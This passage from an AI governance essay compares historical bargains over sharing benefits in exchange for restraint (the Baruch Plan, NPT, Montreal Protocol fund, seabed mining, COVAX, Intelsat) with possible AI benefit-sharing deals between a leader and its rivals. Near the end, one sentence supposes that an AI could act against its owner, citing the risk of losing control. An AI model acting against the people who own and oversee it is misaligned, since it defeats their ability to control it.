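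Baruch and Gromyko also disagreed about punishment. Baruch thought that a country could seize one of the authority's plants and have a bomb within 12 months, so he wanted swift penalties that no great power could veto. Gromyko insisted on keeping the veto. Zaidi and Dafoe side with critics who thought the dispute over the veto was pointless, since a serious breach by a great power would have left the others with little to threaten except war, and they could go to war without a UN vote.

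Baruch's plan included one answer to the commitment problem, which was to spread the authority's plants around the world. In the American report his plan drew on, the purpose was to leave a balance of facilities among countries if the system collapsed. Each side could then have responded to a breach.

But better terms would probably not have saved the plan. In August 1945, Stalin had started a crash program to build a bomb. Gromyko later said he was certain Stalin would not have given it up, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years and wanted the bomb to deter Soviet troops in Europe. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, neither side showed any sign of changing its position in six months of debate.

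Ten of the commission's 12 members voted for the plan at the end of 1946, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The Soviets tested their own bomb in 1949. The number of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that AI researchers mostly treat the plan's failure as a warning, though some have revived its idea of international control. The failure is particularly relevant to a leader that offers benefits to stop a rival from seeking power, because a government that feared its rival's bombs did not see cheap electricity as a substitute for having its own.

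### Restraint in return for technology

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty placed fewer demands on countries that already had nuclear weapons. Its text, in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, separates states that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 from all others. The others promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. In return, they have a right to take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology. All members also promise to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament.

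The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's promises are easier to enforce against countries without nuclear weapons than against those that have them. Countries without the weapons have to account for their uranium to inspectors, who worked in 190 states in 2024. The nuclear powers only have to negotiate, and the treaty sets no deadline or target for reducing their arsenals.

Countries have received nuclear technology, though on a modest scale. In June 2025, IAEA head Grossi reported in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* that the agency's technical cooperation program had €135.4 million in 2024 and supported 151 countries and territories. That averages about €900,000 each. Much of the agency's help is for health and farming, including radiotherapy machines for Kenya, Malawi and Niger. These figures exclude the reactors and fuel that countries sell one another.

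Under the treaty, fewer countries have acquired nuclear weapons than many people expected. President Kennedy warned in 1963 of a vast increase in nuclear-armed states within a decade. Stafford and Trager note that about 40 countries can build nuclear weapons but only nine have them. They think civilian nuclear assistance helped persuade countries such as Egypt and Ukraine to forgo nuclear weapons, although protection by nuclear-armed allies also limited their spread. Some critics worry that the assistance spread knowledge useful for weapons.

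Disarmament has gone less well. The world had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) by SIPRI, a Swedish research institute. This is far below the Cold War peak of roughly 70,000, but SIPRI expects the number to start rising. The New START treaty, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

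In May 2026, a conference to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement for the third time in a row. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence barring Iran from ever seeking nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under IAEA safeguards. Inspectors could report the evidence they had earlier found of undeclared nuclear work in Iran, but the treaty's members could not agree on what should follow.

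Any member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can withdraw with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, and SIPRI estimates that it now has about 60 warheads. The right to withdraw is dangerous, but it also gives the nuclear powers a continuing reason to share technology. Similarly, in Stafford and Trager's model of AI, the leader keeps sharing because the laggard could resume the race.

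### Paying for restraint

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limited chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foams because they were destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. Rich countries had caused most of the damage, while poorer ones were just beginning to use the chemicals on a large scale. China and India stayed out of the agreement until rich countries promised in 1990 to help pay for alternatives.

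The Multilateral Fund covers the extra cost of switching. If a factory has to spend $2 million on new equipment that will save it $500,000, for example, the fund might pay $1.5 million. The fund supports developing countries that use less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person a year, according to the Green Cooling Initiative's *Ozone Protection Fund* (2024).

Each side has ways to hold the other to the bargain. Donors approve projects over many years and can withhold later payments if a country doesn't do the work. Under the protocol, poorer countries' ability to meet their obligations depends on receiving money and technology, and a country that doesn't get enough can ask the members to consider its case before they treat it as a violator. DARPE's *The Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol (MLF)* explains that rich and poor countries have equal numbers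 of seats on the committee that runs the fund. Members also restrict trade in the chemicals with countries outside the agreement, so staying out is costly.

The donors have largely paid. By the members' 2002 meeting, the fund had disbursed about $1.5 billion of the $1.6 billion approved in earlier rounds, according to a press release on CSRwire. The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* gives a total of $4.5 billion by June 2026. The fund had approved 10,584 projects in 144 countries and completed 86 percent of them. In 2025 it approved 286 projects worth $138 million, according to its year-end review, *2025*.

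Many of the chemicals also warm the planet, and the fund estimates that recipient countries avoided emissions equivalent to 51.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 1995 and 2021. At $40 a tonne, that is worth about $2 trillion, or roughly 450 times the amount the fund has approved. The fund did not cause all of this reduction, since some factories would have switched anyway. But it was an excellent bargain for the donors even if it caused only a tenth of the reduction, which would still be worth about 45 times the amount approved.

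It was also cheap, at about $130 million a year shared among dozens of rich countries. The donors needed the recipients to cooperate, because chemicals released in India or China would have damaged the ozone layer over Europe and America too.

### Dividing a prize before anyone wins it

Lumps of rock rich in nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese lie scattered across the deep ocean floor. In the 1970s many governments expected companies to start mining them soon. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, declared the seabed beyond national limits the "common heritage of mankind". A new International Seabed Authority would license miners, collect payments and share the proceeds, with particular attention to developing countries.

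The terms were demanding. Under one payment option, a company would have paid 5 percent of the value of its metals in the first ten years of production and 12 percent afterward. The terms also required the company to explore enough seabed for two mines and let the authority reserve one of the two areas for poorer countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise. The company also had to sell the Enterprise, on fair terms, any technology it needed but couldn't buy on the open market.

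The United States, Britain and West Germany, which were among the countries best placed to mine, rejected these terms and did not sign the convention. By the early 1990s, nearly all the countries that had ratified it were developing countries, and commercial mining looked far off.

In 1994, just before the convention took effect, governments adopted an agreement that rewrote its mining rules. It removed the compulsory sale of technology, the detailed payment schedule and the duty of member states to finance the Enterprise's first mine. It also reserved a seat on the authority's council for the world's largest economy. Many industrialized countries then joined, but the United States still did not. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters under American law, without going through the authority. By then the authority had licensed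 only exploration, so it had no mining revenue to share.

This is the closest precedent for the Windfall Clause, because governments agreed on how to divide the profits before anyone had made any. They didn't know which mining company would succeed, but they knew which countries had the technology. Those countries could see that they were likely to profit, so they objected, and they got much of what they wanted before any of them had made money.

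Poorer countries also gained something from the rewriting. A 12 percent charge raises no money from miners who ignore it, and the weaker rules brought most of the potential miners into the agreement. Negotiators of an AI agreement could face the same choice between generous terms that those leading in AI reject and modest terms that they accept.

### Sharing in a shortage

COVAX, set up in 2020, was meant to stop rich countries from buying all the early Covid vaccines. The World Health Organization ran it with Gavi and CEPI, two bodies that fund vaccines.

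Countries would buy doses through a common pool. The pool would first supply each country in proportion to its population, until it had enough for 20 percent of its people. Donors would pay for the doses for 92 poorer countries. The goal was to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021.

Governments that joined COVAX could still buy vaccines on their own. Rich countries funded COVAX while signing their own contracts with manufacturers, and those contracts took much of the early supply. COVAX relied heavily on the Serum Institute of India, but India restricted vaccine exports for much of 2021 as infections surged at home. In April 2021 the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that high-income and upper-middle-income countries had received 87 percent of the 700 million doses given so far, while low-income countries had received 0.2 percent.

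COVAX delivered its billionth dose in January 2022. When it closed at the end of 2023, it had delivered almost 2 billion doses to 146 countries and territories, and Gavi estimated that it had prevented 2.7 million deaths in the poorer ones. It came close to its target, but two years late, after many people had already caught the virus.

The main obstacle to sharing COVID-19 vaccines in early 2021 was scarce supply, not money. The program cost rich countries little, but every dose they sent abroad left one fewer for voters at home. AI could create a similar conflict. If computing power is scarce after a breakthrough, a government may willingly send foreign aid but reserve the chips for its own hospitals, companies and army, which would make a promise of access least reliable when access is most valuable.

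### Shares in the satellites

In the early 1960s the United States led the West in satellites and rockets. It could have built a worldwide communications system and sold the service to other countries, but it invited them to become co-owners instead. Intelsat began in 1964 with 11 founding countries. Each member's government, or a telecommunications body it chose, put up capital and received a share of the ownership and votes.

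The United States kept control at first. Its representative, a private company called Comsat, held 61 percent and managed the system. Under the temporary rules, that share could not fall below 50.6 percent, although Comsat needed some support from other members for important decisions. Permanent rules, which took effect in 1973, tied each member's share to its use of the system, so a country responsible for 5 percent of the use would provide about 5 percent of the capital and receive 5 percent of the returns. They also capped any member's votes on the governing board at 40 percent. As other countries' use grew, the American share fell to about a fifth by the 1990s.

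Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached global coverage in 1969. It had more than 140 members when it became a private company in 2001. Members got what they had paid for, and no leader had to hand over a windfall afterward because the members already owned the returns. Bostrom's Open Global Investment model relies on the same principle.

The United States had a practical reason to share. An international phone call requires equipment at both ends, so an American satellite was worth little without foreign ground stations and foreign telephone companies willing to use it. The United States also wanted a Western system in place before the Soviet Union could offer one.

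Shared ownership of Intelsat did not end rivalry. When France and Germany built their own communications satellite, Symphonie, the United States agreed to launch it only if they did not use it to compete commercially with Intelsat. This helped convince European governments to build their own rocket, Ariane. A country may welcome a share in the leader's project and still build an alternative if the leader controls something the country can't do without.

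### What separates the bargains that delivered?

| Bargain | What the providers promised | What they wanted in return | Who could enforce the promise | What they delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (1946) | To give up American bombs and share nuclear know-how | Inspections and no bombs elsewhere | A new UN authority | Nothing |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Peaceful technology and talks on disarmament | No new nuclear-armed states | Members that could threaten to leave | €135 million in technical cooperation in 2024; 12,187 warheads remained in 2026 |
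| Montreal Protocol's fund (1990) | The extra cost of replacing harmful chemicals | An end to their use | Recipients that could delay their own cuts | $4.5 billion in approved funding by June 2026 |
| Seabed regime (1982) | A share of mining revenue | Legal access to the minerals | An authority with power only over members | No mining revenue by April 2025 |
| COVAX (2020) | 2 billion vaccine doses by the end of 2021 | Participation in a common pool | Nobody | Almost 2 billion doses by the end of 2023 |
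| Intelsat (1964) | Ownership, votes and service | Capital, ground stations and traffic | Co-owners, through votes and contracts | Global coverage in 1969 and over 140 members by 2001 |

Six hand-picked cases cannot establish a rule. Four features might explain why some bargains worked: payments spread over time, benefits that the provider could withdraw, a low cost to the provider, and a provider that still needed the recipients. These features can combine in 16 ways, so many explanations would fit six cases. Both clear successes had most of the features, which makes it hard to tell which ones mattered. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the Baruch Plan as a single observation that one large shock might have changed, and they recommend studying how people made their decisions instead of relying on the outcome.

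Sharing benefits in installments is not enough to make a promise to share them credible. COVAX delivered vaccines in batches, and seabed miners would have paid every year. Installments helped the ozone fund because each side could respond if the other stopped cooperating, whereas the power to withdraw a benefit restrains only the recipients.

How much countries must give up seems more important. The ozone fund and the IAEA's technical program each spend about $150 million a year, a small sum for rich countries. The promises that were not kept, or were kept late, would have required powerful countries to give up something they valued highly, such as nuclear weapons or the first vaccines.

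This is discouraging for large AI pledges. In the earlier race between two developers, the loser needed at least 29 percent of the prize for mutual caution to be stable, or 1.5 percent if the value of extra wealth diminished quickly. If the prize was $1 trillion, those shares would be $290 billion and $15 billion. Even the smaller amount is more than three times what the ozone fund has approved in its history. A winner might be able to afford either, but in none of the six cases did a government or company voluntarily hand over anything like $290 billion.

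These bargains also tended to work better when the provider needed the recipients. Ozone donors needed poorer countries to stop using the chemicals, and Intelsat's American owners needed other countries to connect to. Nuclear powers still need other states not to build bombs. With COVAX, rich countries had some interest in stopping the virus abroad, but they could protect much of their own population first. The Baruch Plan failed despite such a need because each side feared the other too much to rely on its cooperation.

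### How far the cases resemble AI

The Baruch Plan is the closest precedent for a leading state offering to put its AI under international control. The comparison is imperfect because nuclear technology then belonged to governments, while private companies develop most AI and already make money from it. Inspectors may also find AI harder to monitor than uranium and nuclear tests. Zaidi and Dafoe add that more nuclear weapons bring little extra advantage once a country can reliably retaliate, whereas AI has no obvious point where further progress stops being useful. A leader in AI might therefore have even less reason to stop developing it.

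When the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over the Baruch Plan, both wanted the bomb, and neither feared an arms race enough to reach a deal. Governments that took the risk of losing control of AI seriously would have a stronger common interest in an agreement, since the AI could act against its owner.

Intelsat is a better guide to a world in which AI companies still depend on foreign chips, customers and data centers. Its members bought their shares early and had something the leader needed. But an international satellite network needs foreign partners because it connects people in different countries. An AI system can design drugs or run factories without a foreign partner, so its owner may stop needing the foreign shareholders.

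The ozone fund has the most encouraging record, and its donors' reason for paying also applies to AI during a race. The donors needed China and India to give up ozone-depleting chemicals. An AI leader that fears disaster similarly needs its rivals to be careful, so it has a reason to pay them while the danger lasts. That reason could disappear after a decisive win, just as rich countries would have had much less reason to keep paying if they had found a way to repair the ozone layer over their own territory alone.
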